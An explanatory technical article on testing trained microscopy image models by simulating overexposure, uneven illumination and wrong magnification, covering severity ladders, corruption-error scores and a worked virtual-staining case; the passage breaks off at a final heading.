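# Testing trained image models with simulated overexposure, uneven illumination and wrong magnification

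## Trained image models, imaging conditions and distribution shift

A perturbation test measures how much a trained image model's performance falls when the tester deliberately alters its input images. The tester takes images with known correct answers, brightens them until the light areas lose detail, shades one side or changes their scale, and then runs the model again. These tests are useful because models often work well in the laboratory that built them and badly elsewhere. *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images* (Oala, Aversa and colleagues, 2022) describes differences between training data and the data in later use as a primary cause of failure, and says that concerns about this have limited machine learning in fields like medicine and environmental surveying.

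### What a trained image model does

A digital image is a grid of numbers, one for each pixel. *Images & pixels*, a chapter of the online textbook bioimagebook, explains that in a microscope image each number usually depends on how much light hit one small patch of the sensor. A trained image model is a program that computes an answer from such a grid using a very large number of adjustable values. Training sets these values by running the program on example images whose correct answers people already have, measuring the error, and adjusting the values slightly to reduce it, many thousands of times. After that, the values normally stay fixed, and the program does the same arithmetic on every new image.

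The form of a model's output depends on its task. A classification model gives one answer for a whole image. For example, Oala and colleagues used expert-annotated microscope images of blood smears to train a network to classify white blood cells.

Segmentation marks which pixels in an image belong to which object. The same group trained a second network to mark cars in drone photographs. Biologists segment cells because they need a cell's outline to measure its size. *A biologist's guide to planning and performing quantitative bioimaging experiments* (Senft, Diaz-Rohrer and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest method, which is to set a brightness threshold and count every pixel above it as part of an object. Lighting matters because the same threshold makes objects shrink or disappear in a darker picture. Trained networks are less crude than a threshold, but they also have only pixel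 values as input.

In image-to-image prediction, the output is a second picture. The most important example here is virtual staining. To see a particular part of a cell, biologists usually attach a fluorescent dye or protein, which glows under the right light. The labels and repeated illumination can harm living cells, and Chao adds in *Virtual staining for real cells* that staining is laborious and limits how many structures one can image at once. A virtual staining model takes an ordinary picture of unlabelled cells and predicts the fluorescence picture that a label would have produced. To train and check the model, researchers photograph the same cells both ways and use the real fluorescence picture as the correct answer.

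### From the lamp to the model

When a microscope camera photographs a white blood cell on a stained slide, light from a lamp passes through the slide, and the stain absorbs part of it. The objective, the lens nearest the sample, collects some of the remaining light and focuses it on the camera sensor. Each photon that reaches the sensor may release an electron, and after a set time the camera measures the charge at every pixel and converts it to a number. NEUBIAS's *Image formation and imaging artefacts course overview*, teaching material from a network of bioimage analysts, divides this process into six stages, which are light source, sample, optics, detector, raw image and processing. It also links typical defects to some of these stages, with bleaching in the sample, blur and shading in the optics, and noise and saturation in the detector.

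In a fluorescence microscope, the lamp or laser only excites the fluorescent molecules, and the much weaker light they emit forms the picture. Bioimagebook's *From photons to pixels* gives a rough estimate that perhaps 90% of that light is never detected. Even a perfect detector would record a noisy picture, because the molecules emit photons at random.

The sensor produces a grey picture with a grid pattern over it. Software then converts this into a finished picture, which is normally all the model receives. Oala and colleagues list seven steps in the conversion: subtracting a constant offset, filling in full colour at each pixel, neutralising the tint of the lighting, correcting the colours, sharpening, removing noise and adjusting the brightness curve. Most of these steps have several possible algorithms, and camera makers choose differently among them. By swapping the algorithms in three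 of the steps, the group made twelve slightly different finished pictures from each raw one.

A stronger lamp or a longer **exposure** time brings more photons to the sensor and so raises pixel values. The microscope's gain, an electronic amplification of the signal, raises them further. An 8-bit image can store only whole numbers from 0 to 255, so if two neighbouring pixels should have values of 300 and 500, the file stores both as 255. This is called clipping, and bioimagebook's *Types & bit-depths* stresses that the loss is permanent. Darkening the image afterwards makes both pixels equally darker but does not restore the difference between them. Training material from JMU, a university in Virginia, compares clipping to measuring adults with a metre stick and recording one metre for each of them.

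**Uneven illumination** comes from the light source and the optics. Arc lamps have a bright centre, laser beams are strongest in the middle, and misaligned parts or imperfect lenses add further unevenness, according to *Quality assessment in light microscopy for routine use through simple tools*. Two cells with the same amount of fluorescent protein then differ in brightness because one lies near the centre and the other in a corner. Typically the light falls off gradually from the middle towards the edges, which is called an illumination gradient, and *Automatic optimization of flat-field corrections by evaluation and enhancement (EVEN)* notes that all images from optical microscopes have the problem to some degree. Software can correct the gradient if the bright side has not already clipped.

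**Magnification** by the objective, together with the width of the sensor's pixels, determines the image's pixel size, which is the real distance in the sample that one pixel covers. With sensor pixels 6.5 micrometres wide and a 20× objective, each pixel covers 0.325 micrometres, so a nucleus 10 micrometres across spans about 31 pixels. With a 40× objective, the same nucleus spans about 62. A person who knows the magnification allows for this difference, but a model trained only on images with nuclei about 31 pixels wide lacks this information unless someone supplies it or compensates by resizing the image first. The microscope's software usually records the pixel size, and MyScope's *Microscopy Concepts* describes the standard way to check it, which is to photograph a stage micrometer (a tiny ruler on a slide) and count the pixels along a known length.

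### Distribution shift and its two sources

Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it receives in use. "Distribution" is meant in the statistical sense of how often each kind of image, paired with its correct answer, occurs. Oala and colleagues call this dataset drift and define it in terms of the imaging chain. Let *x* be the raw sensor reading, *y* the correct answer and Φ the processing, so that the model's input is Φ(*x*). In training, the pairs (Φ(*x*), *y*) follow some distribution *D*. With the same cells and correct labels, another laboratory's camera applies a different processing Φ′, and its pairs (Φ′(*x*), *y*) follow a distribution *D*′. There is drift whenever *D*′ ≠ *D*.

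That definition covers only processing, and the group says its software cannot yet reproduce drift from the lens or the sensor. A shift that arises anywhere in the imaging chain can be called an imaging-condition shift. It comes from how someone took or processed the picture, through exposure, lighting, focus, magnification or the instrument. A sample shift, by contrast, is a change in what the picture shows, such as another cell type, another patient group, a different tissue preparation or a new form of disease.

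Either shift can occur without a change of microscope. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested a change in imaging conditions in *Uncertainty-Guided Selective Adaptation Enables Cross-Platform Predictive Fluorescence Microscopy*. They photographed human stem cells on one instrument in brightfield, where light passes through the cells, and in phase contrast, where extra optics turn tiny delays in the light into visible contrast. They trained a network to predict stained nuclei from the phase-contrast images. On phase-contrast images, the correlation between predicted and real pixel values was about 0.98 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none). On brightfield images, it was about 0.16, and the network missed some nuclei and predicted false ones in the background. The drop came from the imaging conditions rather than the biology, though the change was much larger than a slight increase in lamp brightness.

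Kalinin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing the sample in *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells*. They trained virtual staining models on A549 cells, a human lung cancer line, and applied them to HEK293T cells, which derive from embryonic kidney. Both sets of images came from the same microscope, the Mantis. Quality dropped, but by less than when the same models were applied to stem cells imaged on a different type of microscope, where both sample and instrument changed. This comparison calls for caution because the kidney set had only eight fields of view and the fluorescent markers differed between the two cell types, so part of the drop may come from the labels. Kalinin and colleagues list varying cell type and microscope independently as future work.

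Separating the two kinds of shift is useful in practice because overexposure and uneven illumination do not change the correct answer. A lymphocyte is still a lymphocyte when the lamp is too bright, and a nucleus stays in the same place when one corner of the field is dark. Yang and colleagues base their method on this idea. They argue that most shifts in microscopy disturb low-level optical properties and leave the relation between image and biological meaning largely stable.

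Overexposure, uneven illumination and wrong magnification largely leave the correct answer unchanged, but there are exceptions. If the task is to measure how much of a protein a cell contains, the measurement depends on brightness, so overexposure ruins it. Clipping can also erase the detail that distinguished two cell types. The true label is then unchanged, but nobody could determine it from the image. A change of scale doesn't alter the number of nuclei, but a segmentation mask or predicted fluorescence image has to be rescaled along with its input.

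When the sample itself changes, the correct output may change too. Infection with Zika or dengue virus remodels the organelles, the working parts inside a cell, and Kalinin and colleagues filmed infected A549 cells over 20 hours because the fluorescence pattern changes as the infection proceeds. The correct fluorescence image of an infected cell therefore differs from that of an uninfected one, and only a new measurement can provide it. Classification can be harder still, because the model may have no category for a form of disease that was absent from training. Still, a change of sample does not always make a model fail. Kalinin and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Tonks and colleagues in which models trained on untreated cells kept working on cells given toxic doses of drugs, while success on new cell types depended on the type.

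### Making a shift on purpose

If a change of lighting doesn't alter the correct answer for a test image, a tester can reuse the image's label, so simulating the defect takes little work. The tester changes the image's pixel values by a rule, keeps the old label and scores the model again. This deliberate, specified change is called a perturbation. Its severity is its strength setting, such as a brightness factor of 1.5, and the resulting difference from the original images is a synthetic shift. A real shift is a difference between unaltered images taken under different conditions, such as the phase-contrast and brightfield pictures above. A stress test is any evaluation under chosen adverse conditions beyond the ordinary test set, using altered images, real ones or both.

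*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested a microscopy segmentation network on images altered in seven ways, at increasing severity: brightness, contrast, brightness curve, blur, noise, file compression and a colour shift resembling a change of stain. Blur, noise and compression had little effect, but changes to contrast, brightness and colour did more damage at high severity. At contrast severity 5, the overlap between predicted and true objects fell to 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the same score for object boundaries fell to 0.26, so the network still found most of the objects' area but got much of their outlines wrong. The study presents these results as a diagnosis of one component's weaknesses, not as evidence that its complete system is robust.

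The reason for this caution is that a perturbation usually alters the finished image, while the real defect it imitates arises at the lamp, lens or sensor and then passes through all the later imaging steps. Oala and colleagues point out that adding noise to a finished image may produce a picture that no camera could have taken. They call a test image physically faithful if a real imaging system could have produced it. Images collected from other cameras meet this requirement automatically, but they are expensive to gather and cover only the conditions present when they were taken.

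### What an ordinary test set leaves out

Developers nearly always report a model's score on a test set, a group of images that they kept out of training. This helps detect a model that has merely memorised its training images, but not one that relies on conditions the training and test images share. Suppose every picture in a collection came from one microscope at one lamp setting. A rule that works only at that setting would cause no extra errors on either the training or the test images. Two models can therefore get the same test score but perform very differently once the lamp setting changes.

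Kalinin and colleagues took their training and test images from different wells of the culture plates, and did not use the test images to make any choices about the models. One of their networks, trained on the lung cancer cells to predict cell membranes, scored 0.88 on test images of those cells, on a correlation measure that discounts noise. It scored 0.26 on the stem cells from the other microscope. A network of the same design trained on the stem cell images reached 0.89, so those images were not too hard for that design. The 0.88 was a sound measurement for one cell line on one instrument, but a user with different cells and a different microscope could not have told from it that the network might do poorly on their images.

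Most users eventually need to apply a trained model to images unlike those it was trained on. According to *MicroscopyMatching* (2026), conventional models for microscopy generally suit one combination of equipment and biological object. Laboratories, however, keep introducing new objects, preparation methods and microscopes. A laboratory deciding whether to trust a model usually lacks labelled images from the new set-up, but it can alter its existing images in an afternoon. It must then work out what the result, for example a ten-point fall in the model's score on overexposed copies or no fall at all, implies about performance on future real images.

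## How the three perturbations are made and how failure is scored

For each of the three defects, Yang and colleagues published a recipe with three settings, and they applied the recipes one at a time to a set of stem cell images. Their network predicted the fluorescence of CD29, a cell-surface protein. All three recipes alter the finished image, whose pixels have 8-bit values from 0 to 255. In the formulas below, *I*(*x*, *y*) is the original value of the pixel in column *x* and row *y*, and *I*′(*x*, *y*) is its new value.

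### Overexposure

The recipe multiplies every pixel value by a factor *k* and clips the result:

*I*′(*x*, *y*) = min(255, *k* · *I*(*x*, *y*)), with *k* = 1.2, 1.5 or 1.7

Multiplying pixel values of 60, 120, 180 and 240 by 1.5 gives 90, 180, 270 and 360, but the file can't store values above 255, so the last two are both saved as 255. Dividing by 1.5 then restores the first two pixels to 60 and 120, but sets both of the others to 170.

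Clipping starts at 255/*k*, so it affects original values above 212 at the mildest setting, above 170 at the middle one and above 150 at the strongest. The damage depends on the image as well as the factor. If an image's brightest pixel is 140, nothing clips even at 1.7, and dividing by the factor restores the original. An image with a background around 200 turns almost entirely white at 1.5. Two laboratories that both report "overexposure at 1.5" may therefore have run quite different tests, and reporting the share of clipped pixels would reveal the difference.

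Yang and colleagues also tried to repair the overexposed images with histogram normalisation, which rescales brightness values to resemble their original spread. Predictions improved only modestly, and artefacts remained where the values had clipped.

A real overexposure adds light before any noise or processing. Suppose a pixel collects 100 photons on average. The random variation is about the square root of that number, which is 10 photons, or 10% of the signal. With a longer exposure, the pixel collects 150 photons and the variation is about 12, or 8%. Multiplying the finished picture by 1.5 increases signal and noise together, so the noise stays at 10%. Where no pixels clip, the simulated picture is therefore noisier than a real one of the same brightness. A longer exposure can also blur moving cells.

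Processing adds another difference, because many ordinary cameras apply a brightness curve that makes the stored value grow more slowly than the light. With a common curve (light to the power 1/2.2), 1.5 times as much light raises pixel values by a factor of only 1.2, and raising them by a factor of 1.5 takes about 2.4 times as much light. Scientific cameras often omit the curve, so the same factor can represent different changes in exposure on different instruments.

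### Uneven illumination

For the gradient, the recipe adds a ramp that rises from zero at the left edge to a maximum *g* at the right edge, and then clips. If the image is *W* pixels wide and *x* runs from 0 to *W* − 1,

*I*′(*x*, *y*) = min(255, *I*(*x*, *y*) + *g* · *x*/(*W* − 1)), with *g* = 40, 80 or 120

At the strongest setting, a pixel of value 100 would stay at 100 on the left edge, but would become 160 in the middle of the field and 220 on the right edge. A pixel of value 180 would become 240 in the middle and clip at 255 on the right. Yang and colleagues call this setting a 120% gradient in their results, but 120 is the number of grey levels added at the right edge, or 47% of the full range.

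Real uneven lighting mostly multiplies the signal. Peng, Thorn and colleagues (2017), in *A BaSiC tool for background and shading correction of optical microscopy images*, use this model of a measured image:

measured image = true image × *S* + *D*

The flat-field *S* is the relative strength of the illumination at each position. The dark-field *D* is mainly a constant camera offset and thermal noise, which are present even when no light reaches the sensor.

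The simulated ramp is added to the pixel values, so it reduces relative contrast, which a real lamp gradient preserves until clipping begins. For example, a cell of value 100 on a background of 80 is 25% brighter than its surroundings. At the right edge of the strongest added ramp, the values are 220 and 200. The difference is still 20, but the cell is now only 10% brighter. Under a lamp 2.2 times as strong on that side, the values would be 220 and 176, and the cell would still be 25% brighter. A network that depends on relative contrast could therefore fail the simulated test but cope with the real defect. The added ramp is closer to stray light leaking in from one side, which Peng and colleagues' method includes in *D*.

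*PHOEBI* (Baranwal, Hasan and Vyas, 2026), a benchmark of about 120,000 phase-contrast images of bacterial mixtures, simulates uneven illumination by multiplying the image by a factor that varies across the field. For a misaligned condenser, the lens that directs lamp light onto the sample, the factor is a ramp of 1 ± *s*, with *s* = 0.15, 0.30 or 0.50. For vignetting, the darkening towards the corners, the factor is 1 − *s* · *r*²/2, where *r* is the distance from the centre and *s* is 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6.

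If nothing has clipped and the tester knows the ramp, the tester can undo the change by subtracting the ramp or dividing by it. A laboratory with a real gradient has to measure it first. *Telomere analysis using 3D fluorescence microscopy suggests mammalian telomere clustering* describes the usual procedure. The microscopist takes 9 to 16 pictures with the shutter closed, at the same exposure time as the real images, and averages them to get *D*, which was about six counts on that instrument. A picture of a uniform fluorescent sample, such as concentrated dye, then gives *S*. Where *S* is 0.8, the camera records a true value of 100 as 100 × 0.8 + 6 = 86, and the correction returns (86 − 6)/0.8 = 100. Peng and colleagues' software instead estimates *S* and *D* from the ordinary images, and it reduced shading with as few as five of them.

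Since many laboratories correct their images in this way, the tester has to decide whether to insert the defect before or after the correction. Baranwal and colleagues insert it into the raw frame before correction, because a real defect would arise there. Their software then divides each image by a heavily blurred copy of itself. With this correction, the ramp and the vignetting lowered the scores of their three models by at most 0.25 points out of 100. When they retrained the models without it, the most sensitive one lost 7.4 points under the ramp and 13.6 under vignetting. The same division would not cancel an additive ramp. In the example above, the cell would still be 25% brighter than its surroundings on the left and 10% brighter on the right.

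### Wrong magnification

The magnification recipe keeps the central part of the image and enlarges it to the original size. With (*a*, *b*) as the centre of the image and *z* as the zoom factor,

*I*′(*x*, *y*) = *I*(*a* + (*x* − *a*)/*z*, *b* + (*y* − *b*)/*z*), with *z* = 1.2, 1.4 or 1.6

Most sampling positions in the zoomed image fall between the original pixels, so the software interpolates their values from neighbouring pixels. At a zoom of 1.4, an image 1,024 pixels wide supplies only its central 731 columns, and a cell 20 pixels wide grows to 28. If each pixel covered 0.325 micrometres before the zoom, it covers 0.232 afterwards. The visible area falls to 1/1.4², or about 51%, of the original field, and at a zoom of 1.6 it falls to 39%.

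A stronger objective usually shows new detail because it collects light over a wider angle. Digital zoom only spreads the existing detail over more pixels and enlarges the noise grains along with the cells. Switching from a 20× to a 40× objective doubles the scale, which is outside the range that Yang and colleagues tested. A factor of 1.2 is closer to the effect of changing cameras, for instance from one with 6.5-micrometre sensor pixels to one with 5.4-micrometre pixels.

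Some tests remove fine detail but keep objects the same size. Al Kafi, Hussain and colleagues (2026) test *EMFE*, a program that looks for malaria parasites in pictures of single red blood cells, by shrinking 128-pixel images to 64 or 32 pixels and enlarging them to their original size. This simulates a poorer lens or a coarser camera, and a model could pass the test and still fail when objects appear larger than in training.

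Shrinking a zoomed image by the same factor approximately restores the middle but cannot recover the discarded border. A real change of magnification is often easier to handle, because the microscope recorded the whole field at the new scale. Yang and colleagues suggest first resampling new images to the pixel size of the training images, to check whether correcting the scale is enough before trying anything more elaborate.

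Magnification is the only one of the three perturbations that moves objects in the image, so in virtual staining the real fluorescence image needs the same crop and enlargement as the input. At a zoom of 1.4, a nucleus 300 pixels to the right of the centre moves to 420 pixels. If the fluorescence image stays unchanged, a perfect prediction counts as a miss. Yang and colleagues' description of the test covers the distorted inputs but not the fluorescence targets, so anyone repeating it has to decide how to handle them.

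Segmentation masks also need the same transformation, but each new pixel should be copied from its nearest neighbour. Averaging would label a strip between objects 3 and 5 as object 4. Cells have to be recounted, since about half may have left the field. Zooming also changes scores measured as distances. *Beyond Accuracy*, the segmentation study, reports a distance between predicted and true outlines, which rose to about 8.3 at its strongest contrast change. On zoomed images, an equally good outline would get a worse score, because a gap of 10 pixels becomes 14. A classification label normally stays the same, unless the crop removes what it refers to.

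### Severity ladders

Testers usually apply a perturbation at several strengths, from mild to extreme. This series, called a severity ladder, shows whether performance declines steadily or collapses at some point.

The best-known design is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and altered them in 15 ways at five severities each, giving 75 altered versions. The 15 "corruptions" include several kinds of noise and blur, snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression. Where possible, the code adds random variation within each severity, so the fog, for example, differs from image to image.

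ImageNet-C tests models on corruptions they have never trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four additional corruptions for tuning, because a model tuned on the test corruptions would look more robust than it is. Of the three perturbations discussed here, ImageNet-C includes only brightness, which it classes as a weather corruption because daylight varies. It has no one-sided illumination gradient, and its zoom blur imitates a camera moving quickly towards an object, so a good score does not show whether a model can handle wrong magnification.

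*MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) applies the five-step design to 12 sets of medical images and chooses the corruptions separately for each set. Blood-cell images, for example, get air bubbles and stain deposits. Brightening and darkening count as separate corruptions. *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification* (Islam, Li and Glocker, 2023) uses six severity levels on chest X-rays and skin photographs. It varies brightness, contrast, sharpness and the brightness curve in both directions from the original image.

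Ladders differ a good deal even for a simple change of brightness:

| Study | Images | Brightness factors |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | stem cells | 1.2, 1.5, 1.7 |
| Di Salvo and colleagues | medical images | for example, 1.1 to 1.9 over five steps |
| Al Kafi and colleagues | red blood cells | 0.7, 1.3 |
| Baranwal and colleagues | bacteria | 0.85, 0.70, 0.55 |

"Severity 3" has no fixed meaning across these studies. Baranwal and colleagues describe their factors as changes in lamp voltage or exposure time, but all of them darken the image, so the test never clips bright pixels and provides no evidence about overexposure. The same severity level can also change an image by different amounts depending on the perturbation. Yang and colleagues found, by several measures of image similarity, that overexposure and scaling changed their images most and the illumination gradient changed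 them least. It is harder to determine which level resembles the conditions a laboratory will meet.

### From errors to a score

The simplest score is the performance drop, which is the score on the unaltered ("clean") test images minus the score on the altered ones. Testing at several severities gives one drop for each, and the tester can report all of them, their average or the largest. Baranwal and colleagues report the largest drop across three severities. Taking the worst of a few fixed settings is a much milder test than an adversarial one, in which someone searches for the small change that most harms one particular model's performance.

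Suppose that a classification model makes errors on 10% of clean images and on 15%, 25% and 50% at three severities of overexposure. A reference model makes 20% errors on clean images and then 30%, 40% and 50%. Its errors add up to 120 over the three severities, and those of the tested model to 90. Hendrycks and Dietterich define the corruption error as the ratio of these sums:

corruption error = (15 + 25 + 50)/(30 + 40 + 50) = 90/120 = 0.75

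A value below 1 is better than the reference. Their relative corruption error first subtracts each model's clean error from every term:

relative corruption error = (5 + 15 + 40)/(10 + 20 + 30) = 60/60 = 1.0

| Score | Tested model | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Average error when overexposed | 30% | 40% |
| Average drop | 20 points | 20 points |
| Largest drop | 40 points | 30 points |
| Corruption error | 0.75 | 1 |
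| Relative corruption error | 1.0 | 1 |

The tested model has a lower corruption error than the comparison model and the same relative corruption error, but its largest drop is bigger. It starts 10 points ahead on clean images, which adds up to 30 points over three severities and accounts for the entire gap between total errors of 90 and 120. Total error is the more useful measure for choosing a model for overexposed images, and it favors the tested model. The relative score shows whether that model withstands overexposure any better, and here it shows no advantage. A related measure, effective robustness, measures how far accuracy under shift exceeds what ordinary accuracy would predict.

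Dividing a model's errors by those of a reference model puts easy and hard corruptions on one scale. Hendrycks and Dietterich use AlexNet, a 2012 network whose average error rate was 56.5% under changed brightness and 88.6% under one kind of noise. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors, usually given as a percentage.

The disagreement in the invented example also occurs in practice. ResNet-50, which is newer and more accurate than AlexNet, has an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105.0%. With JPEG compression, for example, AlexNet's error rose from 43.5% on clean images to an average of 60.7% on compressed ones, an increase of 17.2 points. ResNet-50's error rose from 23.9% to about 46.7%, an increase of 22.8 points. ResNet-50 still made fewer errors than AlexNet, but compression raised its error rate more. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness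 itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that better clean accuracy explained most of the apparent progress.

The relative score becomes very large when a corruption hardly affects the reference model, because the denominator is then close to zero. Di Salvo and colleagues use the same two formulas, but average the error over the classes so that common classes do not dominate. VGG16 did better than AlexNet on the first score (93 against 100, where lower is better) but worse on the relative score (114 against 100). However, VGG16's average accuracy fell slightly less than AlexNet's, by 14.6 points against 15.8. An average of many ratios can differ from the ratio of two averages, which is a good reason to publish the raw drops too.

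Averaging over corruptions also hides how much the score depends on which ones are included. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) points out that two corruptions overlap when networks that withstand one also tend to withstand the other. A benchmark with five kinds of noise and one kind of lighting change therefore mostly measures resistance to noise. Separate results for exposure, lighting and scale are more useful than their mean.

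The basic score under the ladder can hide a failure. Disease detection models usually output a number, and the user flags every image above a threshold. Islam and colleagues found that AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks diseased images above healthy ones, mostly stayed stable under their perturbations, but the rates of correct and false alarms at a fixed threshold shifted. If overexposure added 0.2 to every output, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but a clinic using a threshold of 0.5 would see many more alarms.

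Scoring predicted fluorescence images presents a similar problem. Yang and colleagues scored them by pixel correlation, mean squared error (expressed as a signal-to-noise ratio) and structural similarity. Doubling every predicted value doesn't change the correlation. Before computing the other two scores, the group histogram-matched the predictions, adjusting their brightness values to follow a reference distribution. This removes much of any overall brightness error. The three scores are suited to measuring where the protein is, but could miss a perturbation that makes the network predict twice as much of it.

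A small drop may also mean that the model's score was already close to what a trivial answer would get. Baranwal and colleagues' three models had F1 scores between 0.61 and 0.67 on clean images. F1 combines missed and false detections, and a perfect score is 1. Answering "all six species are present" for every image scores 0.59 on their test set. Lighting changes lowered the models' F1 by at most 2.2 points, but this is weaker evidence of robustness than the same drop would be for a model that started at 0.95.

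Failure can also be scored without knowing the correct answers. In a companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and Dietterich change a photograph in tiny steps and count how often the model's answer changes from one frame to the next. For ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, the top answer changed in 15.6% of steps when the scale changed gradually. This score measures only stability, so a model that always gave the same wrong answer would score perfectly.

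### Running the test

A sound test varies only the perturbation, so the model, its decision thresholds and the software that prepares the images must stay fixed. Al Kafi and colleagues pass each altered image through their complete pipeline, including its own colour correction, and score it with a classifier that they trained beforehand. Retraining the model or choosing a new threshold on altered images would instead test how well the model adapts.

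The clean and altered scores should both be computed on all the test images, with the same labels. A malaria study also titled *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) instead measures performance under noise and blur on 50 images per class that the model had already classified correctly. Every model then starts at 100%, and altering the images cannot raise its score. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 clean images correctly, and a perturbation makes it misclassify 10 of those but correctly classify 4 of the 10 it had got wrong. Its accuracy on all 100 images falls from 90% to 84%, a drop of 6 points. On the 90 selected images, it falls from 100% to 89%, a drop of 11 points. Different models would also be tested on different images, since each gets different ones right.

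Changing one factor at a time shows which one caused a drop in the score, although a new microscope usually changes several at once. The file format can introduce a second change unnoticed. ImageNet-C images are stored as lightly compressed JPEGs, so every "noisy" picture in the benchmark also has slight compression damage. A tester can avoid this by using a lossless format or by altering images in memory just before the model receives them. A run at zero severity (a factor of 1, a ramp of 0, a zoom of 1) should reproduce the clean score exactly, and if it doesn't, there is an error in the code. Baranwal and colleagues ran a check of this kind and got the same results on clean images as in their main experiments.

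One trained model is a small sample because training involves random choices, which are determined by a number called the seed. Networks that differ only in their seeds can perform similarly on clean images but differently on altered ones. Di Salvo and colleagues average over three seeds. Yang and colleagues train five networks for each configuration and report the mean and standard deviation, but they leave out runs that were unstable or failed to settle, so the standard deviation covers only successful runs.

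The test images are also a sample, and its effective size is often smaller than the number of images. Al Kafi and colleagues tested on 5,643 cells from 40 patients, and cells from one patient's slide share its stain and lighting. Treating the cells as independent would make the result look far more certain than it is. To get an interval for their clean accuracy, they repeated the same procedure 2,000 times, drawing 40 patients at random with replacement and recomputing the score from all of each patient's cells. Baranwal and colleagues likewise resample whole bacterial mixtures for their main results.

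To get an interval for a performance drop, the tester should compute the clean and altered scores on the same patients in each resample, then subtract the altered score from the clean one. An unusually easy group of patients raises both scores, so the subtraction cancels much of the variation due to which patients were drawn. The interval for the drop is therefore usually narrower than the separate intervals for the two scores would suggest.

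## A worked case: predicting fluorescence from transmitted-light images

Yang and colleagues applied the three recipes to a virtual staining network, and also tested networks of the same design on real changes of optics and microscope. They mainly wanted to present a method for repairing a failing model, so they report the repair more fully than how much the perturbations worsened the model's performance.

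### The task and the network

The cells were mesenchymal stem cells from human bone marrow. CD29 (integrin β1) is a surface protein that in these cells also gathers around the nucleus. The group labelled it by fixing the cells with a chemical that kills them and then applying antibodies. *Progress and new challenges in image-based profiling* (2025) lists the need for fixing among the reasons for predicting stains from unlabelled images.

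CD29 is not directly visible in an unstained image, so a network has to infer it from fine differences in texture. Yang and colleagues chose it because it is hard to predict. Nuclei are easier because they are visible without a stain. Imboden, Liu and colleagues (2021), from the same laboratory, had earlier predicted eight proteins from phase-contrast images of mesenchymal stromal cells in *Investigating heterogeneities of live mesenchymal stromal cells using AI-based label-free imaging*. The average correlation with the real stain was about 0.77. It was lower for proteins concentrated in parts of the cell, such as CD29, than for evenly spread ones.

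The model is a U-Net, a common design for networks whose output is an image. Its first half shrinks the image in eight steps, halving the width and height each time, so an image 1,024 pixels wide becomes a grid 4 values wide. The second half enlarges it in eight steps. Each step is a convolutional layer, which slides filters 4 pixels wide across its input and computes a weighted sum of the values under them. Because the filters are small, the first layer responds to edges and texture. Values in deeper layers depend on much larger areas, up to whole cells. Direct links between the two halves carry fine detail, which keeps outlines sharp in the prediction.

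The group used 70% of the images for training, 15% for choosing settings and 15% for testing. They trained the model to reduce the average squared difference between predicted and real pixel values. *Foreground-aware Virtual Staining for Accurate 3D Cell Morphological Profiling* (2025) criticises this common error measure because it gives an empty background pixel as much weight as a pixel inside a cell, so networks also learn to reproduce background noise.

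### What the three scores measure

Let *t* be the true value of a pixel in the fluorescence image, *p* the predicted value, and *t̄* and *p̄* their averages. The Pearson correlation is

correlation = Σ(*t* − *t̄*)(*p* − *p̄*) / √(Σ(*t* − *t̄*)² · Σ(*p* − *p̄*)²)

It is high when the prediction is bright and dim in the same places as the real stain. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends on the size of the errors:

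PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(*L*² / average of (*t* − *p*)²)

*L* is the largest possible pixel value. A PSNR of 20 means a typical error of 10% of the full brightness range, and a higher PSNR means smaller errors.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two images:

SSIM = (2*t̄p̄* + *c*₁)(2*s*ₜₚ + *c*₂) / ((*t̄*² + *p̄*² + *c*₁)(*s*ₜ² + *s*ₚ² + *c*₂))

The averages are now taken over the patch, *s*ₜ² and *s*ₚ² are the variances of its true and predicted values, *s*ₜₚ is their covariance, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are small constants that keep the ratio stable in dark or flat patches. The ratio is 1 when the true and predicted patches are identical.

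Correlation over a whole image can stay high while fine detail disappears. Imboden and colleagues dimmed the light that excites the fluorescence, recorded images at nine intensities and trained a new network at each. The whole-image correlation stayed above 0.8 throughout, but correlation after a filter that picks out local changes in brightness nearly halved in dim images. Part of that fall came from noise in the real stain, which no network could predict, and part came from worse prediction of local detail. A network that loses the CD29 signal around the nucleus might therefore show only a small drop in whole-image correlation.

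### Changes in the images and in the predictions

Yang and colleagues measured how much each perturbation changed the images in several ways. Cosine similarity compares the lists of numbers that a pretrained network computes from two images. Shannon entropy measures how widely the pixels spread over the available brightness values:

entropy = −Σ *f* · log₂ *f*

where *f* is the fraction of pixels at each value. Four pixels at 60, 120, 180 and 240 have an entropy of 2 bits. After overexposure by a factor of 1.5, two of them share the value 255, and the entropy falls to 1.5 bits. These measures lie behind the earlier finding that the gradient changed the images least.

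The errors in the predicted stain also differed by corruption. On strongly overexposed images, the network produced saturation artefacts and signal that was absent from the real stain. Under the gradient, its predictions had a brightness bias across the field, which a biologist comparing cells at opposite edges could mistake for a difference in protein. On zoomed images, it predicted cell shape and the CD29 around the nucleus less accurately.

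Histogram normalisation could not repair the overexposed images because it gives all pixels of the same brightness the same new value, so clipped pixels remain identical. Retraining the network gave better predictions from the same clipped images. Yang and colleagues describe the saturation artefacts as corrected, but retraining cannot restore the lost values either. The network has to infer the stain in a clipped area from the surrounding pixels, so its prediction there is based on less evidence, even if it looks clean.

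### Retraining the first layers

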